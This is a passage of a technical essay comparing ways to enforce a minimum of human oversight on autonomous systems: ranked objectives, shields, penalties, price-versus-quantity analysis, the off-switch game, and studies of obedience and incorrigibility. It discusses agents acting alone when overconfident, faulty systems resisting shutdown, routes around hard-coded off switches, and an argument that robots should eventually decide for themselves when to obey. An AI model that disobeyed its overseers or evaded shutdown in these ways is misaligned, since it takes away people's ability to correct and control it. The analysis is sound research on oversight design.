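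At *d* = 0 the difference disappears, because D is never negative and so its average can be zero only if the car never crosses unsupervised. This is the same as removing that level from the profile. A limit above zero suits a minimum that is itself an average, such as a rule that a person must inspect at least one delivery in twenty. The earlier cap on the driver's time, 10% of the expected journey, uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose, limiting how much human help the car may request.

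### Ranking oversight above efficiency

A designer can also rank the objectives, so that the planner considers time and effort only after it has done as well as possible on oversight. This is called a lexicographic ordering, as in alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) added two refinements. The ranking can differ between parts of the state space, and each objective can have some slack, a small loss that the planner may accept to do better on the objectives below it.

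The method works by elimination. In each state, the planner starts with all the actions and scores them on the top objective. It keeps those that score within a margin η (eta) of the best, then scores the survivors on the next objective, and so on down the list. To keep the total loss within a slack of δ (delta), Wray and colleagues set

η = (1 − γ) · δ

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the planner gives up η at every step, the losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ), or δ. With γ at 0.99 and a total slack of 10, for example, each action may fall short of the best by at most 0.1.

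Ranking the objectives guarantees that the final policy comes within a slack δ of the best achievable result on the top one. If the top objective is to minimise unsupervised crossings and δ is zero, the planner will not add an unsupervised crossing to save time. But the best achievable result may not be good. Suppose the driver falls asleep when the car is halfway past the truck, so that every available action is unsupervised. A strict ban would leave the planner with no permitted action. A ranking would still select the action that involves the least further driving without a person, so it handles emergencies better than a ban, but it does not guarantee that a person will be involved.

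A ranking of objectives favours oversight only if the designer puts oversight at the top. In Wray and colleagues' example, a car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. While the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time, but it can add up to ten seconds to use roads where the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it minimises the driver's fatigue first. On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the alert driver gets a more direct route and the tired driver gets a longer one with more autonomous driving. Human involvement therefore falls as the driver tires. This makes sense if the car drives better than a tired person, but a required minimum of oversight would stop human involvement from falling below a set level.

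Ranking takes more computation than adding up weighted costs, but not prohibitively more. On road networks from ten cities, Wray and colleagues' method took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long on an ordinary processor. They also prove that a weighted sum cannot always reproduce the policy that a ranking gives, which bears on whether a heavy weight on oversight could replace a required minimum.

Rankings that change from place to place can conflict. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, compute a separate policy for each context, such as a highway or a construction zone, then combine them. Suppose a time-first policy sends the car down the street with the parked truck. If an oversight-first policy applies on that street and turns the car back, the car would circle indefinitely.

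To find such traps, Rustagi and colleagues give the goal a value of 1 and every other state a starting value of 0, then work backwards through the joined policy. Any state whose value remains 0 has no route to the goal. The repair keeps the policies of the higher-priority contexts fixed and replans the lower-priority ones, moving up the priority order only if the conflict persists. If oversight-first streets have the highest priority, the car would normally choose another route before reaching the truck. The method always succeeds if a conflict-free policy exists, but it enforces whatever priorities the designer supplies. In Rustagi and colleagues' example, a car in a construction zone puts avoiding uneven surfaces ahead of pedestrian safety.

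### Blocking actions at run time

All of these methods build the minimum into the planner. A shield, by contrast, is a separate program that checks each action just before the system carries it out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe two arrangements in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The shield can give the system a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the system choose and replace any unsafe action. The second works even with a finished controller that nobody can retrain.

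To build a shield, the designer needs a precise rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. It finds every state from which the system can obey the rule forever, and the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is one of those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Opening the valve adds up to two litres a second, and once open it has to stay open for at least three seconds. Those three seconds could add six litres while nothing drains out. A check that reacted only when the tank was nearly full would come too late, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

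A shield of this kind guarantees that the system never breaks the rule, but only as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then lead to a violation. It never runs out of permitted actions, because it keeps the system in states where at least one safe action remains.

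A rule that the car must not enter the oncoming lane until the driver has approved fits this framework well, because the shield only has to check whether an approval has arrived. A rule that somebody must supervise the car throughout the crossing is harder to enforce. If the model allows for the driver to fall asleep at any moment, the shield has to block every supervised crossing, even if the driver looks alert at the start. The designer can either leave sleep out of the model, which weakens the guarantee, or accept a small probability of breaking the rule.

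Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that once a rule tolerates some chance of harm, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In their example, the probability of harm may not exceed 0.5. The system arrives at one of two places with equal probability, and each place offers a safe action and a harmful one. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one place meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to cause harm. When the system arrives at one place, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it must therefore block the harmful action in at least one place, and it will sometimes interfere with a policy that was within the limit.

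A common shortcut is to judge each action by how much it raises the risk from the current state. Heck and colleagues show that shields built this way do not guarantee a limit on total risk, because several individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The same problem affects an oversight rule that depends on estimated risk. Suppose a car must ask its driver whenever the chance of a crash exceeds one in 500. It could make fifty crossings, each with a one in 600 chance of a crash, without asking, and the total crash risk would be about 8%.

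A shield can avoid this by keeping a record of the risks the system has already taken. Heck and colleagues tested several such shields. One that assumed the worst about every path not taken was safe, but in their tests it permitted only the actions that a classical shield would. One that assumed the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. Their most promising shield adds to its list of permitted histories while the system runs. It keeps the full guarantee and permits significantly more than the other safe shields, though the list may have to become very long.

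Shields are better suited to oversight rules about events than to rules about probabilities. A shield can enforce "no crossing without approval" completely and with minimal interference, but it cannot do the same for "no more than a 1% chance of an unsupervised crash". The approval rule is easier to guarantee because it is weaker, as an approved crossing can still end in a collision.

### When nobody answers

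A minimum of oversight that depends on a person fails if that person is absent or never agrees. In the extreme case, the system's only level of autonomy is to ask before acting, and it never gets approval. To find the lowest-cost route to a goal, a planner needs at least one proper policy, meaning one that is certain to reach the goal from every state. If the system can only keep asking, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the planner has no finite cost to minimise.

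The trouble starts well before that point. In the navigation simulation, a request costs 2 and a refusal costs 3. If the driver agrees to each request with probability *p*, and the car's only option after a refusal is to ask again, the expected cost of getting a yes is 2/*p* + 3(1 − *p*)/*p*. This is 7 when the driver agrees half the time and 47 when the driver agrees one time in ten, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

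How the car behind the parked truck responds to silence depends on how the designer wrote the floor:

| Floor | If nobody ever answers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy profile without unsupervised crossing | The car waits |
| Average of at most one unsupervised crossing in ten trips | The car crosses alone on up to one trip in ten and otherwise waits |
| Oversight ranked above arrival, with no slack | The car waits |
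| Arrival ranked above oversight | The car crosses alone |
| Shield that requires approval | The car waits, since staying put is always a permitted action |

Basich and colleagues' solution, full human control, works when there is a driver in the car, but not in an empty taxi. A time limit after which the system acts alone would also end the wait, as it did for the meeting assistants in California, but it removes the minimum of oversight exactly when nobody is paying attention.

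The remaining option is a fallback, a state that the system can reach without permission and stay in without causing harm. For a car, this might be a parking space. The designer adds "safely parked, task unfinished" to the planner as a second possible ending with a high but finite cost. The car then doesn't have to wait forever for approval, but it still never crosses without it.

A fallback helps only if the system can always reach it. Designers could check this with Rustagi and colleagues' test by treating the fallback as the goal and assuming that nobody ever responds. The car would be stranded in any state with a value of zero. A shield could then keep the car out of such states, just as it stops the valve from opening too late. In the parked truck example, the car should confirm that it has both an approval and an attentive driver before it pulls out, because stopping in the oncoming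 lane is not a fallback.

Stopping can be harmful even at low speed. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic signals went dark across major roads, and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. According to the company's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

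The confirmation check was occasional, so it was not a strict floor, but a strict floor would share one of its weaknesses. A single event can make every vehicle request confirmation at once. Suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Koopman noted that such vehicles are generally programmed to stop and request remote help when unsure.

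A stop that is safe for one car can be hazardous when many cars stop at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

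Waymo has since planned better emergency procedures and a software update that will let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports. The update should shorten the queue by reducing how often the cars request confirmation. An operator that wanted to keep the confirmation check would instead need enough staff to handle requests from the whole fleet at once, or a rule that sends cars to park before they reach the intersection.

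## Is a required minimum anything more than a very high price?

A car that waits behind the truck until somebody approves the crossing behaves as if crossing without approval had an enormous cost. For a fairly wide class of problems, one large number in the planner's cost function could do the same job as autonomy profiles or shields, but only under conditions that real systems often don't meet.

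### When a penalty works like a ban

Suppose that every unsupervised crossing carries a penalty *P*, and let *G* be the most the car could ever save by crossing alone. In a finite problem where the designer knows every cost and probability, *G* is an ordinary number, and the designer needs only

P > G

Crossing alone then always adds more cost than it saves, so the lowest-cost policy never includes it. The planner minimises cost over the remaining actions, exactly as it would under a ban. Raising the penalty *P* further makes no difference, because the car never incurs it. If the driver responds promptly and approval has a cost of 2, any penalty above 2 is enough to rule out crossing alone.

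If the penalty applies to the harm and not to acting alone, it has to be larger, because harm follows only some of the time. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, calculate how much larger for an AI agent that chooses at each step whether to act or to ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The agent and the person share the same costs: one for each request, one for each act of oversight, and a penalty *P* for each unsafe action. Suppose that every unsafe policy has at least a probability *h* of leading to an unsafe action. Overman and Bayati's theorem states that the best policies are all safe, and use no more oversight than safety requires, if

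P > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ) · h)

Asking and overseeing at every step forever has a total discounted cost equal to the two costs added together and divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. This total replaces *G*. If both costs are 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty must exceed 20 when unsafe policies always end in an unsafe action, and 2,000 when some do so only 1% of the time.

The proof counts the penalty in full no matter when the unsafe action happens, even though the model discounts later penalties. The formula therefore gives too low a penalty when the unsafe action comes long after the decision that led to it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this delay. It proves that, for systems with known, deterministic dynamics, a finite penalty is always enough, provided that once a failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number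 of steps *T*. The paper's threshold for the penalty contains the factor 1/γ^T, which is about 194 when γ is 0.9 and the failure is 50 steps away. A penalty for acting alone avoids this problem because it applies immediately.

A system that learns its policy by trial and error may only come close to obeying a ban. Overman and Bayati trained two language models on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One model played the agent and the other played the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky decision points on average, and at 3.9% of the safe ones. This is a good result for a system that learned only from penalties, but under a ban the agent would have asked at every risky point. Over 10,000 risky decisions, it would act about 60 times without asking. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees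 safety when the policy is a neural network. They also warn that very large penalties can make learning harder, although they cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints.

### A price for a limit on the average

Some minimums apply to an average, such as the limit of one unsupervised crossing in ten trips. Here C is the ordinary cost, D counts the unsupervised crossings and *d* is the limit. The standard way to turn such a limit into a price is to minimise

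E[Σ C] + m · (E[Σ D] − d)

The number *m*, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of each unsupervised crossing. For any *m* of zero or more, the lowest value of this sum can't exceed the true cost of the best policy within the limit, because the second term is zero or negative for any policy that obeys the limit. The best *m* brings that lowest value as close as possible to the true cost, and any remaining difference is called the duality gap.

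Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for problems of this kind if costs are bounded, the policy can choose actions at random, and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof relies on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, a third exists whose frequencies and costs are the averages of theirs. The curve of best achievable trade-offs between cost and unsupervised crossings therefore has no dents, so every point on it is optimal at some price. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that solving a constrained problem is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers.

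Slater's condition fails for a complete ban, because no policy can make fewer than zero unsupervised crossings. In that case, the equivalence has to come from the penalty argument.

Even when the gap is zero, only the costs are sure to match, and the behaviour may still differ. On the clear afternoon, asking costs 2 and crossing alone costs 0.5, so the right price for crossing alone is 1.5. Both options then cost 2, and the planner has no reason to cross alone on one trip in ten rather than on every trip or none. At a price of 1.49 it always crosses alone, and at 1.51 it always asks. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties are poorly suited to problems that allow some risk. The difficulty shrinks if conditions vary from trip to trip, because the two options will then rarely cost exactly the same.

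Finding the price takes work as well. Paternain and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy at the current price, raises the price if the policy exceeds the limit, lowers it if the policy is below the limit, and repeats. They note that specifying the limit is often considerably simpler than specifying the price that produces it. A designer who wants one unsupervised crossing in ten can write that down directly, but would need to know what both options cost to arrive at a price of 1.5.

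### What happens when the estimate is wrong

These results all assume that the planner's model is correct. Suppose that asking a person costs 10 and always prevents a harm that would cost 1,000,000. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1 in 100,000. A system that estimates the probability at 1 in 1,000,000 puts the expected loss from acting alone at 1, so it doesn't ask. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then over a million actions the system saves 10 million in human time but causes about 100 harms, which cost 100 million in total.

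Knowing that a probability is uncertain does not restore the equivalence between a required minimum and a price. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the duality gap is positive when the designer knows only the range that a transition probability lies in. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

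A harm missing from the model is the extreme case, because the planner in effect gives it a probability of zero. Even if asking cost only 0.01, the system would act alone. Raising the cost of the harm from a million to a billion would not change its decision, since the planner multiplies that cost by zero.

A flat penalty on acting alone fixes both problems. At an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, any penalty above 9 makes the system ask, and a penalty above 10 works even if the estimate is zero. So the advocate of prices is right that a high enough penalty protects against bad estimates, but it does so by making the estimate irrelevant. To set such a penalty, the designer has to decide that the system's risk estimate should not count in these states, which is the same decision a floor requires.

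### Changing rewards and absent people

A penalty that works may stop working when somebody changes another part of the cost function. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for being at its target orbit, any penalty above zero kept it safe. When they rewarded it for being anywhere near the target position, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. A third reward function, which discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, required at least 136. None of these changes looks like a safety decision. A delivery company that doubles the cost of lateness could likewise make crossing alone worthwhile again without changing the penalty, but a ban would still rule it out.

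The equivalence also requires a limit on how much the system can lose by obeying the rule, and there is no limit when the person it must wait for is absent. As with the drowsy driver behind the truck, if the wait is long enough, the system loses less by acting alone and taking the penalty. A larger penalty only lengthens the wait before the system acts alone, whereas a ban makes it wait indefinitely.

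The better outcome depends on the consequences of the delay. A car taking a passenger with chest pains to hospital should probably not wait all night for approval, but a program about to delete a company's records can wait until morning.

In Overman and Bayati's model, if the agent asks and nobody oversees it, it still carries out the action it proposed. Their theorem assumes that at least one safe combination of agent and human behaviour exists. If the proposed action is unsafe and the person never checks, there may be no such combination, and then no penalty can create one.

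### How much evidence it takes to lower a floor

A designer who starts with a required minimum of oversight may want to remove it once the system has a good record. In the example, removing it requires showing that the probability of harm per action is below 1 in 100,000. If that probability is *p*, the chance of *n* independent actions without harm is (1 − p)^n. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 300,000 actions, so a record of that many actions without harm shows with 95% confidence that the probability is below the threshold.

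Medical researchers call the same calculation the rule of three: if no harm occurs in *n* patients, the upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero does not show that a treatment is harmless, and that the count's value as evidence depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. For an autonomous system, a year without complaints is much weaker evidence of safety than a year of inspected actions with no harm found. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can also make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. After 3,000 harmless actions, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate of harm is far lower.

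Shorter records can be misleading. A system whose true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 per action has a 37% chance of completing its first 10,000 actions without harm. A system that is safe enough to act alone can also fail the test. If its true probability of harm is 1 in 1,000,000 per action, it has about a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in 300,000 actions. One harm raises the number of actions required to about 474,000.

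Keeping the person involved during the trial costs 10 × 300,000, or 3 million, as much as three of the harms it is meant to prevent. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000,000, each later action without a request saves 9 on average, so the trial recovers its cost after about 333,000 more actions. A large fleet could get through that many actions quickly, but a single hospital robot that makes 20 such decisions a day would need 41 years just to finish the trial.

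*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the same point about road deaths. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the cars' death rate were close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A lower death rate would take even longer to estimate, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

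In supervised trials, the person supervising may also prevent the failures that the designer wants to count. Kalra and Paddock describe how, after a test driver takes over, developers work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. The evidence then depends partly on the accuracy of that reconstruction.

These numbers support caution about removing a required minimum, but they do not show that the minimum was right. Failing to prove that the probability is below 1 in 100,000 does not prove that it is above that level. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving cannot settle the question before cars go on sale. They recommend new testing methods and regulations designed from the start to change with the technology.

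### When the floor is the costlier mistake

Now suppose a regulator believes the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 and requires approval for every action, but the true probability is 1 in 1,000,000. Each request costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 1, so the required minimum wastes 9 per action, or 9 million over a million actions. A system that estimated the probability correctly and counted the cost of human help would act alone and avoid the waste.

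This is a tenth of what the overconfident system lost, at 90 per action. The cost of an unnecessary request can never exceed the cost of asking, whereas the cost of a missing one can be far greater. But a floor imposes its smaller loss on every safe action it covers. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the actions have a true probability of harm of 1 in 10,000, that the rest have 1 in 1,000,000, and that the system always assumes the lower figure. The floor wastes 9 on each safe action and the price loses 90 on each dangerous one, so the floor is better when

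90 · f > 9 · (1 − f)

This is true when *f* is more than one in eleven. If only 5% of the actions are dangerous, the floor loses about 8.6 per action on average, while the price loses 4.5. A broad floor can therefore do worse than an overconfident planner, even when the person always prevents the harm, as in this example.

A regulator can judge the danger correctly and still set a wasteful floor by misjudging the cost of asking for approval. If a shortage of operators raises that cost to 200, asking is no longer worthwhile even at a probability of 1 in 10,000, where the expected harm is 100. A system under the charging design would then stop asking, but one under the floor would still have to.

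### Weitzman's criterion

Economists have long compared the two approaches for controlling pollution, where a government can tax each unit or limit the total. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), shows that the choice makes no difference if the planner knows all the costs and benefits, given the usual assumptions about their shape. For every quantity there is a price that produces it, and calculating either takes the same information. One approach can therefore be better than the other only when the planner is uncertain about the costs or benefits.

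In Weitzman's model, a planner chooses either a price or a quantity for some good and has to keep to it for a while. The producer then learns its true costs and responds. For oversight, the good could be the number of actions that a person checks each day. A penalty for every unchecked action has the same effect on the decision as a payment for every checked one. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

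Δ = σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2 · C″²)

Here σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of what one more check costs. C″ is how fast that cost rises with each additional check. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more check changes, and it is negative because that benefit falls.

Suppose the cost of a check rises by 1 with each additional check, and the designer's estimate of that cost is typically wrong by 10. If the benefit of a check falls by 4 with each additional one, Δ is −150, so a fixed number of checks is better by 150 a day. If it falls by only 0.25, Δ is 37.5 and a price is better. When checks cost 10 more than expected, a price leads to ten fewer of them. Losing those ten matters little unless each lost check makes the next one much more valuable. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, applies the same test to separate governments. Each should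 use a price if its marginal benefit is less steep than its marginal cost, and a quantity if it is steeper.

Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight leaves the number uncertain, and too few would be a disaster while extra ones would be useless. Staffing a remote operations centre is similar, because with too few operators, the queue of cars keeps growing, and extra operators sit idle. The company should therefore set the number of staff directly.

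High stakes alone do not make the value of an extra check fall steeply as the number of checks rises. If each of a thousand actions has the same small, independent chance of causing a harm of 1,000,000, every check is worth the same amount. The marginal benefit is large but constant, which favours a price. Uncertainty about the danger doesn't favour a required minimum either, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. In Weitzman's model, it affects both designs equally because the planner has the same information when setting a price or a quantity.

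This is consistent with the example of the overconfident system, because the two cases differ in who estimates the danger. Weitzman's producer needs to know only the price and its own costs. A system that weighs the cost of human help must also estimate the harm that the person would prevent, and the overconfident system got that estimate wrong. His comparison therefore applies better to a flat penalty on acting alone, because the designer judges the danger when setting it.

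Some of Weitzman's other assumptions carry over well. A rule in deployed software usually stays in place until the next update, and a car can observe how long its operator takes to answer better than a designer can predict it. Others carry over less well. Weitzman assumes that a detailed schedule of prices for different circumstances would be too expensive to draw up, but software can easily store a different penalty for every state the designer thinks to list. The formula also relies on an approximation for small errors in cost, so it is of little use when the person is entirely absent. The producer in his model always delivers the quantity required, whereas a car without an operator stops.

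Weitzman also observes that prices can be disastrous in more circumstances than quantities can. For example, when each additional unit costs about the same, a small error in the price changes the quantity enormously. In the parked truck case, each approval costs 2 however many there are, and lowering the price from 1.51 to 1.49 takes the car from always asking to never asking. If each check instead becomes much more expensive as operators approach their limit, setting a price leads to almost the same number of checks as setting a quantity.

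For a fleet, a price has another advantage over a uniform quota. If the cost of asking varies independently from car to car, a single price leads to more checks where operators are free and fewer where they are busy. This advantage disappears when every car's costs rise together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Such an event also makes checks more valuable. Weitzman shows that this correlation between cost and value favours quantities, because a price leads to fewer checks when they are worth most.

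## Does a system charged for human help ask less as its confidence grows?

A planner penalised for asking a human for help asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty. An answer has value only if it could change what the planner does. As the planner becomes more certain that its action is good, whether or not that certainty is justified, it expects fewer refusals, so asking is worth less and it asks less often.

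### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this effect with a robot that is considering an action of uncertain value to a person. The robot's goal is to maximise value for that person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The person then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

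Suppose the person always allows an action with a positive value and stops one with a negative value. Waiting then yields the full value of every good action and 0 in place of every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives in this case, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The proof requires the robot to treat the person's choice as evidence about the action. If the robot models the off switch as a random event, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

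Waiting is free in this game, so a charge for asking has to be compared with the size of the gain. Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Compared with the better of acting alone and switching off, asking a perfectly informed person gains

s · φ(m/s) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/s)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at *x*, and Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of *x*. When *m* is positive, the gain is the average loss the person would prevent.

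When *m* and *s* are both 1, φ(1) is 0.242 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the gain is 0.083. If *s* falls to 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 0.054 − 0.023, or about 0.004. At a cost of 0.05 per request, the robot asks when *s* is 1 and acts alone when *s* is 0.5. It stops asking when *s* drops below about 0.85.

| Mean *m* | Standard deviation *s* | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Decision if asking costs 0.05 |
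|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.396 | Ask |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | Act alone |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.199 | Ask |

The last row is an exception. More evidence has narrowed the estimate but also moved the mean to 0, so the robot can't tell whether the action is good or bad, and a person's answer is valuable. Higher stakes also make asking more worthwhile. If every outcome in the third row mattered 12 times as much, the gain would be 0.051 and the robot would ask.

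### When the confidence is unjustified

Suppose the robot estimates *s* at 0.5 when the true figure is 1. It acts alone, giving up a gain of 0.083 to avoid a charge of 0.05 for human help, so it loses 0.033 per action. It estimates that about 23 in every thousand actions are harmful, when the true number is about 159. If *s* is actually 2, it loses 0.346 per action.

An error in the mean can cause a far larger loss. If the true mean is −1 and the true *s* is 1, acting alone loses 1 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.033 after the charge for the request, a difference of 1.033 per action. The robot also stops receiving the refusals that would have exposed the error, so it won't discover the error unless it can observe the harm directly. The competence-aware system had the opposite problem, because it handed over too often and so lost the evidence that it could have managed alone.

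Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

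Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the person's reliability. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer to a fixed share *e* of requests. With *m* and *s* at 1, the gain from asking, before any charge, becomes 0.083 − 1.167*e*. With a charge of 0.05, asking is no longer worthwhile once the person is wrong more than about 3% of the time. Above about 7%, asking does more harm than good even without a charge, because most of the actions are good and the person's mistakes block them. Mistakes do less harm in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, since their imperfect person errs mainly when little is at stake.

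Their result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about the action. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide.

### The dispute over obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a robot should become less obedient as it learns, if its model is right. In their setup, a person orders an action at each step and the robot chooses whether to comply. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that is best by that estimate. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys. Eventually it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow,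 but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

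Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one would be the best choice under any preferences it can represent. If it often finds no such preferences, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

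*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines errors that a system cannot notice. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system calculates the −50 as +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average across all cases, which is more than the person could gain from the rest.

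Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty system still calculates that continuing is better than stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof does not apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. If engineers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the system disobeys. In nine cases out of ten this gives 1, and in the other it gives 0, so the average is 0.9.

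Hard-coding fails if the system can reach the same outcome by a route on which nobody can press the switch. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to take that route. A large reward for shutting down also makes the correct system shut down, so it achieves nothing. A reward that only compensates for shutting down works if the route would leave the system slightly worse off, but not if it would leave it slightly better off. An oversight floor that applies only in listed states has the same weakness as hard-coding if the list leaves out a route.

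Carey also describes a case in which Milli and colleagues' proposal to try the robot out before trusting it fails. Suppose the software records a better action and a worse one under the same name. Its predictions of the person's choices look perfect during the trial, but afterwards it always performs the worse action. The trial can detect missing features that make the person's orders puzzling, but not an error that also distorts the comparison between predicted and actual choices. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

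Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference above the task, so that the agent's confidence no longer affects whether it asks. The agent scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, multiplied by a weight α₁. Keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and completing the task have successively smaller weights. If α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truth, reversibility and the task, and *B* is the largest value the task can have, Nayebi requires

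2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2B · α₅

The left side is what the agent loses by acting alone instead of waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain on those other objectives. The agent therefore waits no matter how confident it is, and even if the person is unreliable. Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, but it is a single sum with finite weights. It works like the flat penalty on acting alone, and a finite weight is enough because the value of the task is capped.

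The drawback of this protection is that the agent requests approval for every action. Nayebi also proves that an agent can satisfy the conditions for obedience in a single decision and still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who stops the agent whenever stopping is the better choice.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps, but only if the discount factor γ is below 0.5, so that each step counts for less than half as much as the one before. This limit arises because the theorem requires a safety margin to exceed 2α₁ · γ/(1 − γ), and the margin is always smaller than 2α₁. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that plans far ahead, with γ close to 1.

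The disagreement is mostly about which errors designers can find before they let a system rely on its own judgement. Milli and colleagues give good reasons to reduce requests for help when the model has passed a meaningful test. Carey's examples are artificial, but a reversed sign or two actions sharing one label are ordinary software faults, and neither makes the system less confident.

### Learning to avoid interventions

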